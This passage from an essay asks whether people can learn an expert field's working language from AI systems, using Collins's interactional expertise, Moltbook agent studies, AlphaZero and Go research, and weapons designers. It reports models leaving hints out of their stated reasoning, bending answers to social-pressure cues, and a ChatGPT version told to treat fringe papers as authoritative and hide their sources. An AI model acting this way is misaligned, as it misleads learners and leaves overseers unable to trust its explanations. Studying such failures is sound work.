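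Collins's objection to language models begins with how scientists develop new ideas. Collins and Thorne argue that experts first work these ideas out in speech, within small groups whose members trust one another, and write some of them down later. They count emails and texts between people who already know each other as speech. Language models learn mainly from the written record, so they get this knowledge late or not at all.

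The TEA laser illustrates the problem. Its circuit diagram showed a lead joining a capacitor to the top electrode. The capacitor was heavy and about the size of a car battery, so anyone working from the diagram would stand it on the bench, and the laser would not work. People who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode. This kept the lead short and so gave it a low inductance, which is the tendency of a circuit to resist sudden changes in current. Scientists only later described the difference in terms of inductance. A language model of the time would have had the diagram but would not have known to mount the capacitor this way.

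The written record is also a poor guide to which ideas deserve attention. When physicists ignored Clapham's paper, they relied mostly on a sense of their field that they had picked up from one another. Collins and Thorne allow that a model might produce the same verdict from the statistics of published work. But a model that filtered out whatever was rare in print would filter out every new idea, whereas physicists stay open to some odd ones. One who ignored Clapham's paper mentioned "the risk in missing an unknown Einstein".

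Collins and Thorne consider placing a model in the physicists' conversations, where it might pick up the physics as Collins did. They expect it would still lack an apprenticeship in physics as a whole, as he did. They also think people learn from a society in a structured way, while models take in text haphazardly. Letting models learn from everybody's speech would not solve this. Scientists control their discussions by limiting who takes part, and Collins and Thorne fear that nobody could control so much talk.

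In June 2026 Collins, Thorne, Evans and Paul Newbury published a classification of 13 ways language models fail. Three concern reflexivity (a system's assessment of its own knowledge), four concern how it interacts with people, and six are simple technical mistakes. *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026), an announcement from Thorne's university, Cardiff Met, describes two of the ideas behind the paper. The first is that people acquire a "classroom sensibility" in childhood, an ability to judge when evidence is sufficient and when to admit that they don't know. The second is that models instead have a "response imperative", a tendency to answer whether or not they have a reliable basis for doing so.

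The response imperative would be a serious fault in a teacher, because a system that always offered an explanation would hide what the field could not explain. When a physicist says nobody knows where a noise comes from, a listener learns something about the state of the field.

### Goats after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne also tested models on a variant of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a game show has a car behind one of three doors and goats behind the others. A contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and lets the contestant switch to the remaining one. Switching wins the car two times in three.

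In 2023 Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass, and it still advised switching. Later versions gave answers that took into account that the contestant could see the car. Collins and Thorne suspect that this was because people had by then discussed the glass doors on the internet, or because developers had corrected the answer by hand, and not because the models had become better at reasoning.

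To check this, they needed a puzzle that nobody had written about. In late April 2025, they asked 20 models about survivors of an apocalypse who play the game with a car and two goats. The contestant has chosen box A, the host has revealed a goat in box C, and the models had to say whether the contestant should switch. The models included six versions of ChatGPT and four of Gemini, as well as Claude, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 and Mistral. All 20 advised switching to improve the chance of winning the car.

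Collins and Thorne explained the original puzzle and its solution to a group of people before asking them the same question. They received 14 replies and set aside the two that gave no reasons and the two that disputed the original solution. All ten remaining replies mentioned that a survivor might prefer a goat, and one person wrote that it was about context.

Excluding four people is a weakness, because the models were not screened in a similar way. But even if all four had missed the point, ten of the 14 people would still have mentioned the goat's value, and no model did. The more important weaknesses are that the models were not independent of one another, since half came from two companies, and that companies have since released much stronger models.

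The theory is also hard to refute with this puzzle. Collins and Thorne predicted that models would solve it within a year or two of publication, because the answer would then be in print. If a newer model mentions the goat, they can attribute that to their own paper. A fair test would need new puzzles each year, to show whether models were improving on problems that nobody had discussed.

The result has limited bearing on premise 4. The models missed something that people know from living among people. An AI that designed drugs might likewise overlook that some patients would refuse a few extra weeks of life if they had to spend them in bed. The official deciding on the drug already knows that and could say so, but doesn't understand the chemistry. The goat result is not good evidence about whether an AI could teach it.

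### Doing the work and learning from it

A model that answers a puzzle from what it has read is not practising anything. AI agents come closer, because they can run experiments and respond to the results. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested ran hundreds of experiments on questions whose answers nobody had published, and the results had not come up in human conversation either. Similarly, KataGo learned Go largely by playing against itself. Some AI systems therefore meet the first condition, even if their judgement about what to do next is poor.

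Collins and Thorne make a similar concession for what they call hypernormal science. Their example is molecular biology, where researchers agree so completely about assumptions and procedures by the end of a PhD that progress consists of solving set puzzles and is limited only by time and resources. They see no reason why machines like those that win games with fixed rules should not contribute to the research front of such a field. They add that any field in which computers do generate contributory knowledge must be close to hypernormal.

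That last remark could protect the theory from counterexamples. If an AI did original work in gravitational wave physics, they could conclude that the field had been hypernormal all along. To rule this out, they would need to say in advance which fields are hypernormal. Still, the concession makes premise 4 weakest in fields like molecular biology, where a machine could do the work and a learner would have less unspoken judgement to pick up because practitioners disagree about so little.

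The second condition is harder for AI systems to meet. An agent whose program crashes will usually read the error message and try something else, but this response to the result may be shallow. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) had models write test items that had to obey certain rules, criticise their own attempts and revise them. The revisions were only modestly better and often broke the same rule again. The study concludes that most of the improvement came from chance, and it found no advantage for models marketed as good at reasoning.

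These models had only their own criticism to go on, whereas the physicists at TAMA could run a physical test by shaking a tube. Kirgis and colleagues' agents are a better comparison because they had experimental results as well as comments from AI reviewers, but they still misjudged what the results established.

A change in what an AI system knows may also not last. The physicist who shook the tube still knew about it the following year and could tell Collins. What an agent works out during a task is lost when the task ends, unless the system stores it or the company uses it in training. A company can train its next model on which molecules worked, and the new model's talk might then reflect that work. But the changes would come all at once with each new version, and a learner would have to find out which earlier claims the model no longer made.

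### The lion case reversed

Collins also objects that machines are not socialised, but his own argument about the lion weakens this point. The lion has the wrong body, yet it learns to talk as the group around it does. Suppose a person spends years talking with AI systems that design drugs. The person cannot compare a million molecules at once, just as the lion cannot sit properly on a chair.

On Collins's account, this should not prevent the person from learning the systems' language. His one proviso in the lion passage, which Collins and Evans reprint, is that the individual must have "the capacity for linguistic socialisation". He denies that computers have this capacity, but in the reversed case the person has to be socialised, and people plainly have the capacity.

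In the reversed case, the AI systems must have a form of life for the person to share. Collins traces a group's form of life to its members' bodies and the situations they find themselves in. AI systems that ran laboratories would be in distinctive situations, such as dealing with failed reactions, contaminated samples and budgets that ran out. They could have a form of life without resembling people, as Wittgenstein's lions do.

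But a group is more than a number of similar individuals. A thousand copies of one model, each answering its own user, are no more a community than a thousand copies of a textbook. Collins could reply that if people cannot socialise machines, machines cannot socialise one another either, and so have no form of life. That claim is partly empirical, and in 2026 researchers gained a large, if unusual, setting in which to test it.

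### The agents of Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum whose members are AI agents, opened in late January 2026. People give each agent instructions about its personality and interests, and the agents then post, comment and vote in thousands of themed communities.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, asked whether taking part changes how an agent behaves. They found no sign that agents learned from votes. An agent's later posts moved no closer to its earlier posts that other agents had liked than they would have if the votes had been shuffled at random. Commenting on a post did not make an agent's later posts more like it either. They also posted 45 requests for recommendations of the most influential users or notable posts. Fifteen drew comments, and only one drew recommendations that referred to real accounts or posts.

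This seems to count against the idea of a machine form of life, but the data cover only twelve days, ending on 8 February. That long among physicists would not have changed Collins's speech much either, though these agents posted far more in that time than he could have.

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covered about a month and reached a more favourable conclusion. An AI judge recognised a recurring pattern of posting as a clear norm in 130 of the 189 communities with at least 100 posts. Agents also seemed to defend these norms. When a scheme for trading tokens flooded Moltbook with near-identical posts, some agents in unrelated communities wrote 886 posts about it, of which 305 were complaints. One agent objected that there were "zero actual conversations". *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) likewise reports that risky instructions were more likely than others to attract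 replies that enforced norms.

Both results could have occurred even if the agents had learned nothing on Moltbook. People have complained about spam on forums for decades, and models' training data includes their complaints. Some of the recurring patterns were also just the token posts, which made up more than half of all posts in the month studied.

Feng and colleagues found that agents tended to post more after their most popular post. This is compatible with Li, Li and Zhou's finding because the two studies measured different things. An agent could post more often after a success without making its later posts more like the successful one.

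The longest of these studies helps explain how communities can differ without their members learning from one another. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, followed Moltbook for 100 days and analysed 42 communities in detail. The communities' vocabularies grew apart, with the average difference between pairs rising from 0.39 to 0.52 on a measure where 0 means identical word frequencies. But agents that stayed a long time did not come to write more like their neighbours. Newcomers already resembled the communities they joined, and agents that fitted in badly stopped posting sooner.

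A visitor to a community of AI agents could probably learn its distinctive way of talking. But the agents would have brought that way of talking with them, from their training and their owners' instructions, so it would not be evidence that they had found anything out together. Physics departments also select people who already talk like physicists, but physicists, unlike these agents, keep changing after they arrive.

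The agents may have had no means of doing so. Li, Han and colleagues say that the agents do not appear to keep any memory of their own history, although Li, Li and Zhou list memory among the platform's features. Li, Han and colleagues also cite a more controlled experiment by Ashery and colleagues, in which language models that interacted repeatedly developed shared conventions without anyone coordinating them.

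### What happens when somebody disagrees

Collins learned much of his physics from arguments, so it matters whether AI agents argue. *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares five Moltbook communities with five on Reddit that covered similar subjects. The study searched for phrases such as "source?" and "that's wrong" to find replies that challenged an earlier comment, and recorded what followed. The table gives averages across the five communities on each site.

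| | Reddit | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that reply to another comment | 66.3% | 6.4% |
| Challenges after which the challenged author returns | 40.9% | 1.2% |
| Challenges that lead to a longer exchange | 38.5% | 0.09% |

They then counted how often the challenged author returned to address the substance of the objection. On Moltbook this happened in four of 1,005 cases. The search phrases were less accurate there, since only about a fifth of the replies they found were genuine challenges, compared with two-thirds on Reddit. Correcting for this narrows the gap with Reddit, but it remains large.

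On this evidence, Moltbook fails the third condition. Its agents could state standards but were hardly ever held to them. This may be due more to the site's design than to the models. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied whether models were directly shown a challenge. GPT-5.4's replies contained signs of correction or clarification 40.9 per cent of the time when it saw the challenge, but less than 8 per cent of the time when it saw either no text or an equally long comment on the same topic that challenged nothing.

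A model given an objection will often respond to it, and a laboratory could make sure that its agents received each other's objections. Moltbook is a poor stand-in for such a laboratory because its agents mostly just talk. Collins and Evans hold that a practice language forms around a practice, so we should not expect one to form without shared work. People could also interfere, because anyone with the right access key could post in the name of a registered agent (*The Moltbook Illusion*, 2026). A study of agents that had spent months designing and testing real molecules together would be much better evidence, whatever its result.

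The fourth condition is that a learner who proposes a bad explanation must be told it is bad. Collins could expect this from Barish, who had a project to protect and no reason to humour him. Current models often do this too, but they can also be swayed by cues about what somebody believes. One standard experiment puts a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question, and models sometimes switch to B. If an official who half understands a drug can sway an AI's answer in the same way, the official will become more confident without being better informed.

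### Borrowed words and unreliable reasons

Even a system that met all four conditions might describe its work misleadingly, because language models learned to talk from people. Suppose that an AI chooses a molecule because of a pattern across thousands of earlier ones that chemists have no word for. When asked why, it gives the kind of reason it learned from chemists, that the molecule forms a strong hydrogen bond with its target. The learner would then become fluent in human chemistry and mistake it for the language of the frontier practice. This objection is more serious than the lack of socialisation, because it could apply however good the system was at its job.

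There is direct evidence that models leave things out when they describe their reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) put hints to the answer into questions and checked whether models acknowledged them. Two methods of scoring the same material rated the stated reasoning as faithful 69.7 per cent and 82.6 per cent of the time. The 13-point gap suggests that nobody yet knows the true rate very precisely. Hints that applied social pressure, such as somebody's opinion, produced less faithful reasoning than hints that involved breaking a rule.

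The study also compared models' answers with the working they write beforehand. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93 per cent of its working and in none of its answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 97.8 and 5.3 per cent. These are rough because they come from a keyword search, but the gap is large. Someone who wanted to learn how such a model reached its conclusions would have to read its working rather than rely on the explanation in its answer.

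*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model can leave a hint out of its written reasoning without that reasoning being unfaithful. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to reconsider option B and find a good argument for it. If its written reasoning then gave the argument but omitted the professor, it would still be a fair account of why B was right. The study used small models, so its results may not apply to the largest ones.

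People are not reliable about their own reasons either. The groups that mounted their capacitors upside down had working lasers, and some of them could not have said why. Newcomers still learned from them by copying what they did. A learner mainly needs to understand the laser or the drug, and an AI's explanation of a drug can be true even if the AI found the drug some other way. The AI's actual method matters more when somebody has to decide how far to trust the next molecule it proposes, because a method that has worked for one family of molecules may fail for another.

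Borrowed words are not a permanent handicap either. Physicists borrowed "noise" from ordinary speech, and years of work on detectors gave it a new and exact meaning. An AI's inherited vocabulary could change in the same way if the results of its work corrected how it used the words. This is the second condition, for which the evidence is weakest.

An overseer could test an AI's explanations without seeing inside the system. If the AI says that a drug works because of a hydrogen bond, a laboratory can make a version without the bond and see whether it still works. The overseer could also use the explanations to make predictions about the next hundred molecules, and compare those predictions with the AI's own. If the AI's predictions were much more accurate, its practice would contain something its explanations had left out.

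## What people have learned from machine play, proofs and explanations

People can sometimes learn from a machine that explains nothing. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and it gives no reasons for its moves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside the program for ideas that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. If the teaching succeeded, the grandmasters learned part of a frontier practice that no human could have taught them, which counts against premise 4.

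### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero's neural network turns every chess position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that a chess concept corresponds to a direction among those numbers, which they represented by a vector v. To find such vectors, they used the program's own choices. AlphaZero explores many continuations before it moves and settles on one. They therefore looked for the simplest vector that scored the positions in the preferred continuation at least as highly as those in an inferior one:

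minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t ≤ T

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's list of numbers t moves into the preferred continuation, z⁻ₜ is the list t moves into the inferior one, and T is the number of moves they looked ahead. The term ‖v‖₁ adds up the sizes of the entries in v, so minimising it sets most of them to zero. (A vector made entirely of zeros would satisfy the inequality trivially, so the search has to exclude it.)

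Schut and colleagues tested whether each concept vector could be taught. They kept a concept only if examples of it helped an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero find the right moves, which eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They also dropped 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts because patterns from AlphaZero's games did not consistently account for them better than patterns from human games did.

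Each grandmaster then studied three or four of the surviving concepts. They first tried to solve four puzzles for each concept, in which the correct answer was AlphaZero's move. Next they saw the same puzzles with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated. Finally they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named the concepts for them or described them in words.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles solved before | Puzzles solved after |
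|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 right answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it further up the board first, which invited Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour weakens the black king's defences by drawing the pawn forward, though it looks like a waste of time. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and still have the better position. If the pawn had not advanced, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand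 and two of four afterwards.

The experiment had no control group, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They accept that the grandmasters may have learned only to look for odd moves, though they think players of this strength do that anyway. They could have checked this by teaching a player one concept and testing them on another. The new puzzles may also have been easier than the old ones.

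The statistics also look slightly off. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but eight gains, three ties and two losses, all in whole puzzles, cannot average 0.85 with a standard error much below 0.3. Even a standard error of 0.3 would make chance an unlikely explanation for the improvement.

All four players were current or former world champions. They already had a complete practice language, and one of them could explain a strange queen move by AlphaZero in ordinary chess terms, saying that it stopped a knight, protected a pawn and prepared for a later pawn advance. Someone who barely knew the rules would have seen only a queen moving. Schut and colleagues say that conveying machine knowledge in other fields may require new language, and that they could avoid this problem because such strong players can learn from examples.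 An official who has to judge a drug could not expect to learn drug design from a dozen molecules. Schut and colleagues also warn that any description in existing words will make a new concept sound like an old one.

### How Go professionals changed

Go provides evidence on a much larger scale, because professionals have had free access to superhuman programs since 2017. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using up to the first 60 moves of each game. For every position, the program KataGo chose its own move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the professional's. The professional's move scored 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo gave its own move a 52 per cent chance of winning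 and the professional's move 49 per cent, the professional's move scored 97.

The quality of play had barely changed in 66 years, but it rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before. These novel moves scored about 0.61 points below other moves before superhuman programs appeared, but only about 0.09 points below afterwards, because novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60.

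Professionals could have achieved some of this improvement by memorising the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues therefore excluded the roughly 40 per cent of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, and found a similar improvement in the rest. They also found it in moves 21 to 50, although by move 21 the sequence was new in 99 per cent of games. Players also responded better after an opponent had departed from KataGo's preferred line. Shin and colleagues then added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the historical record, so that moves copied from those games would not count as new, and the rise in novelty hardly changed.

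These tests make it unlikely that players had only memorised whole games, but they are less effective at ruling out partial copying. A professional can memorise a sequence in one corner and use it on a board that is new everywhere else, or learn a rule of thumb that usually leads to KataGo's second-best move. Such a player has learned something useful but may be unable to explain why the move works.

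A time trend alone cannot show that the programs caused the improvement. The review *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new software, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. News of AlphaGo's victory reached both groups, so players seem to have needed to use a program themselves to improve. The review also cites research by Choi and colleagues in which younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

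*Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) reports that superhuman AI disrupted openings only modestly and briefly compared with the changes seen across four centuries of recorded games. Professionals may have quickly abandoned old sequences and then settled on those the machines played. David Silver, who led work on AlphaGo, describes the machines' sequences as the new norms in *AI Finds A Way* (2026). Players could therefore have returned to standard openings and still be playing better, since the new standards may be better than the old.

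Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, looked beyond openings and measured how far the fate of one part of the board depended on the others. They used KataGo to estimate who would end up controlling each point, added a stone at random, and recorded which groups and contested areas shifted together. They repeated this many times to build a network of dependencies, and used its largest eigenvalue as a measure of strategic tension. This value is high when many parts of the board are so closely linked that a single move affects several at once.

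In professional games, tension was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has stayed above its old level. Professionals now play positions nearly as entangled as those of a superhuman program. AlphaGo cannot have started the rise, which began around 2008, when programs were improving but still far weaker than professionals. Professionals handle these positions less well than the programs do. They still make more mistakes as fights accumulate in the middle of a game, while the error rates of the AI programs in the comparison seem to stay low.

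This is good evidence on whether people can keep up with a changing practice, which is the part of premise 2 that the argument most needs. Professionals learned of the changes from a machine and, to a considerable extent, followed them. But they already spoke the language of Go and could discuss what the programs showed them with other professionals. None of these studies tested a beginner without either advantage, who had KataGo but no human company.

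### Proofs that nobody has to understand

Mathematicians can learn from machines too, but they may learn very little from a correct proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI system. Once a program has verified one of these proofs and mathematicians have checked the formal statement, they can use the theorem without knowing which idea made the proof work.

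Mathematicians who struggled to learn from Thurston's papers on foliations could ask him about them. Readers of machine-written manuscripts would need access to the system that wrote them, and would have to trust that its explanations were sound. Formal checking would not catch a false explanation of why a proof works, because the proof itself could still be valid.

A specialist who took two weeks to understand each manuscript would need nearly 28 years to read them all. Formal checking lets people who want the results skip most of that work, but it also removes a reason to learn the ideas.

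The number of mathematicians who have read or cited a manuscript would be poor evidence that anybody has learned from it. It would be more convincing if a reader used its central idea to solve a problem that the manuscript did not mention. To show interactional expertise, the reader would have to discuss the proof in a seminar, say which step was the hard one, and answer questions about what would go wrong if one of the assumptions failed.

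### Guidance drawn from experts' behaviour

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) report in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* that language models can put into words what practitioners do but cannot explain. As learners, they recruited people online who had never tutored mathematics and asked them to reply to children's mistakes.

Cho and colleagues used real online tutoring conversations with children in their first five years of school. Each conversation ended with a mistake by the child, such as answering 99 to 6 times 9 plus 2. Earlier researchers had collected a novice tutor's reply to each mistake and an expert's alternative. Cho and colleagues gave 320 of these examples to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked it to extract the way expert teachers think, and it produced a list of eight steps.

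They compared this list with three other kinds of guidance and with no guidance at all. One was a three-step framework that the earlier researchers had developed by interviewing four expert tutors. GPT-4o generated the other two, one without the conversations and one with them but with an instruction to produce exactly three steps. Participants studied their guidance alongside three worked examples, did a practice question, and then replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o marked the replies out of ten for usefulness and for how caring they were. The gap in the table is the average mark for the experts' replies minus the average for the novices' replies to the same mistakes.

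| Guidance the novices received | People | Gap between experts and novices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| From GPT-4o without conversations | 85 | 0.48 |
| From GPT-4o with conversations, in three steps | 94 | 0.46 |
| From interviews with expert tutors | 87 | 0.43 |
| From GPT-4o with conversations, in any number of steps | 91 | −0.09 |

Novices with the eight-step list scored about as well as the experts, and half a point better than novices with the framework from the interviews. That half-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it came from the marks for caring, and there was no clear difference in usefulness. The second step was for tutors to acknowledge the child's effort, and about 60 per cent of replies in that group began with something like "Good try". People can follow such an instruction without understanding how children learn arithmetic.

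The marking is another weakness, since GPT-4o both wrote the best guidance and judged the results. Cho and colleagues asked eight experienced tutors to mark a sample of replies without knowing their source. The tutors' rankings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness. A model from another company, xAI's Grok, produced a similar pattern of marks.

Even so, the experiment suggests that a record of what experts do can teach people things that the experts leave out when interviewed. Some builders of TEA lasers, for example, could not have said why they mounted the capacitor upside down. A model given enough video of working and failed lasers might have detected the difference, and newcomers could then have learned it from the model. If chemists expect to be displaced, it may be worth recording how they respond to failed experiments as well as asking them to write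 down their methods.

But the guidance came from human practice, since GPT-4o only summarised what expert tutors who had worked with children for years did. It could not have done this for long after the last tutor retired, because methods and children would change and there would be no new replies to learn from. To challenge premise 4 directly, researchers would have to apply the method to a machine's practice. They could give a model several hundred decisions by a drug-design system, have it write guidance, and test whether chemists who used the guidance predicted the system's next choices more accurately.

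### Fluent talk and bad physics

A learner can also become fluent in a language that is useless for judging the work. *Large language models eroding science understanding*, by Collins, the physicist Hartmut Grote and others, shows how easily somebody could build a machine that teaches such a language. They made two customised versions of ChatGPT, one on gravitational waves and one on the fine structure constant. This constant, about 1/137, sets the strength of electromagnetic forces. Physicists can measure it but do not know how to derive it from anything more fundamental.

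Grote and another physicist, Patrick Sutton, chose ten papers on each subject from viXra, a website for alternative theories. Their colleagues uploaded the papers and told the chatbots to treat them as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. Choosing the papers took about ten hours for each subject, and nobody had to retrain the model.

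The physicists then asked five questions about the constant and six about gravitational waves, and marked each answer out of ten. Ordinary ChatGPT scored between 6 and 10, and the altered versions between 0 and 2. One altered chatbot's explanation was that the constant follows from the best way of packing spheres. The other described LIGO's detections as real signals, but as waves in the vacuum rather than ripples in spacetime. The markers had chosen the papers themselves, so they knew what a fringe answer would look like, but the difference in scores is too large for this to matter much.

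Suppose somebody learned about the constant only by talking to the altered chatbot for a year. They would come to find it normal to mention the golden ratio. The physicists who ignored Clapham's paper relied on a sense of what normal physics looks like. This learner would have such a sense too, but it would be wrong, and more conversation would only strengthen it. If they asked about an objection, the chatbot would answer from the same ten papers, and if they asked for sources, it would hide where its claims came from.

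Checking the claims against measurements would not necessarily help either. Several of the papers contain formulas that give almost exactly the measured value of the constant, but anyone who combines enough familiar mathematical constants can find a formula that fits a number they already know. Physicists take little notice of such formulas because they have seen many of them, while a learner without that experience would take agreement to many decimal places as strong evidence for the theory.

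An alert learner might have noticed one clue. In its full answers, the chatbot derived the same number from sphere packing, from knots in spacetime, from a constant in the mathematics of chaos and from the geometry of the golden ratio, and it called such formulas "independent but mutually consistent". One number would not normally have so many unrelated origins. The learner could press the chatbot on this, much as Collins pressed Barish on noise, but they would need some reason to be suspicious, and people rarely question a teacher who has never seemed wrong.

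The learner could consult ordinary ChatGPT and would get a different answer, but would not know which system to believe. Agreement between systems might be more misleading. Collins and his co-authors invented a LIGO detection in which a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merged with a neutron star of ten, and asked several ordinary models to write it up. Only one or two of the responses mentioned that neutron stars cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None mentioned that LIGO could not have identified such a merger, because the signal's frequency would have been too low.

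If three systems each missed a tenth of such errors independently, all three would miss the same error one time in a thousand. If they missed errors for a common reason, all three could miss the same one as often as one time in ten. The LIGO example is an imperfect test of this because the prompt presented the detection as a fact and asked for a paper about it. Some of the models might have objected if asked whether the detection was possible, but a learner who did not already suspect a mistake would have no reason to ask.

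Other people who had learned from AI might not notice either. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) reports that players on an online platform used less varied openings as they did more analysis with AI. AI may not be the only cause, since *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* notes that Go openings were already converging before superhuman programs existed. People with the same teacher are still likely to share its mistakes, so a second opinion from one of them is less useful.

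The fringe chatbots show what somebody could do on purpose. Ordinary ChatGPT gave broadly correct answers to all 11 questions, so a learner who used it would have picked up the accepted view on them. The invented detection is more relevant to oversight, because it required knowledge of how LIGO finds its signals and the ordinary models failed on it.

### An imitation game for people taught by machines

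None of these studies tested interactional expertise. The grandmasters and Go professionals chose moves, the novices wrote to children, and in the study of fringe chatbots the physicists marked the machines' answers rather than a learner's. Nobody asked a person who had learned from AI to talk with practitioners about their work. The grandmasters' comments come closest to a record of such talk, because Schut and colleagues asked them to describe their thinking at every stage. Other strong players could read those comments with the dates removed and try to identify which came after the lessons.

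A direct test would use an imitation game. Researchers would recruit people with no training in a specialism but a reason to learn its language, such as science journalists or officials who award grants. They would assign them at random to one of three groups for at least a year:

1. The first group talks with practitioners, by email and in person, and goes to their conferences.
2. The second group spends the same number of hours talking with AI systems and has no contact with practitioners.
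3. The third group only reads.

All three groups would have access to the same papers. The reading group is necessary because learners in the other two might owe their success to the papers rather than the conversation.

At the end, practitioners who had not taught anyone would write new questions. Learners and practitioners would answer them in a supervised room without devices, so that the second group of learners couldn't use the AI to answer. An editor would remove obvious stylistic habits, because people who have spent a year with a chatbot may write like one. Other practitioners would then read pairs of answers, one from a learner and one from a colleague, and say which one the colleague wrote.

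Each group would receive an identification ratio. The second group's ratio should be about as low as the first's if AI systems can replace practitioners as teachers, and closer to that of the group that only read if they cannot. Collins took his tests alone, but comparing groups requires more people. Researchers would need about 90 independent judgements per group to have a four in five chance of detecting a difference between ratios of 0.1 and 0.5. Fifteen learners per group with six judges each would be roughly enough, though somewhat more would be safer because judgements of the same learner are not fully independent.

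Some of the questions should contain a hidden mistake, like the detection that LIGO could not have made. Someone who has spent a year among gravitational wave physicists ought to object that the signal's frequency is too low, whereas someone taught by the models that Collins and his co-authors tested might miss the mistake and write a fluent answer about the black hole. Finding such mistakes is also closer to an overseer's work than answering questions about established facts.

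A failure by the second group would be hard to interpret if the learners were still improving when tested. Researchers could reduce this problem by testing everyone every few months and checking whether the scores had levelled off. They would also have to repeat the experiment as AI systems improved, since a result with one year's models might not apply to the next year's.

A success might mean only that the second group had learned the physicists' language secondhand. To test whether people can learn the language of a machine's own practice, researchers would need a field in which the machine works differently from people but some people have come to understand how it works. Go may be the best candidate. Professionals who have studied with KataGo for years could judge whether someone taught only by AI talks sensibly about KataGo's moves, at least in the opening, where they understand its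 play best.

Both versions of the test depend on competent human judges. If an AI had to judge instead, the learners might pass because they shared its mistakes. Practitioners could write and mark questions now for later use. But some of the answers would go out of date, as Collins's answer about the Einstein Telescope did, and nobody would be left who could ask a good follow-up question.

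## Whether a small remaining human practice is enough

A field could deliberately keep some practitioners so that somebody could still ask those follow-up questions. According to Premise 5, this would not be enough. Small size alone would not rule the group out, but to keep a practice language alive, it would have to recruit newcomers, do work that could prove its members wrong, and talk about that work. To help anyone judge what AI produces, it would also have to keep up with the machines. A profession that lost its central activity on a known date provides good evidence on the first three requirements.

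### Weapons designers without tests

On 23 September 1992, American scientists set off a nuclear explosion called Divider under the Nevada desert. Congress had already passed a moratorium on testing, and the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia have since had to vouch for the country's weapons without exploding any. The designers kept their jobs and computers but could no longer use test explosions to check whether they were right.

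MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that nuclear weapons could eventually be effectively lost if design stopped and nobody trained a new generation of designers, because much of what designers know is tacit. People who later wanted the weapons could not simply copy the old ones and would partly have to reinvent them.

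MacKenzie (1996) reprinted the article in *Knowing Machines*, and some of its evidence is historical. In 1942, when many physicists thought the science was largely settled, the first plan for Los Alamos provided for 43 people. Less than three years later, the technical staff was about 3,000. The laboratory had taken on some extra tasks, but many practical problems had also turned out to be much harder than they looked on paper.

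The rest of the evidence comes mainly from interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of the laboratories. They described a designer's judgement as a feel for what will work and for when to trust the computer programs that simulate an explosion. One tried to write a classified textbook containing everything a designer needs to know, but failed because "It's too dynamic". A new designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, mostly by working alongside senior colleagues. The community was small even when it was thriving. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s, down from eighty around 1976, and another put the later figure at about seventy.

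Older interviewees remembered an earlier moratorium, which began in 1958 and lasted three years. Some senior staff left, and those who remained relied more on the programs. One said that people began "to lose touch with reality". When testing resumed, an explosion showed that the designers had badly underestimated how ageing affected their weapons. The designers seem to have talked more confidently during those years, although they had less reason to. This looks like the distortion that Collins and Evans predicted.

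These recollections date from thirty years after the events. The laboratories had spent the 1980s arguing that they needed tests, so their staff had a reason to stress what a test ban would destroy. But the story also includes a result that embarrassed the designers, which makes it more believable.

### What the laboratories did next

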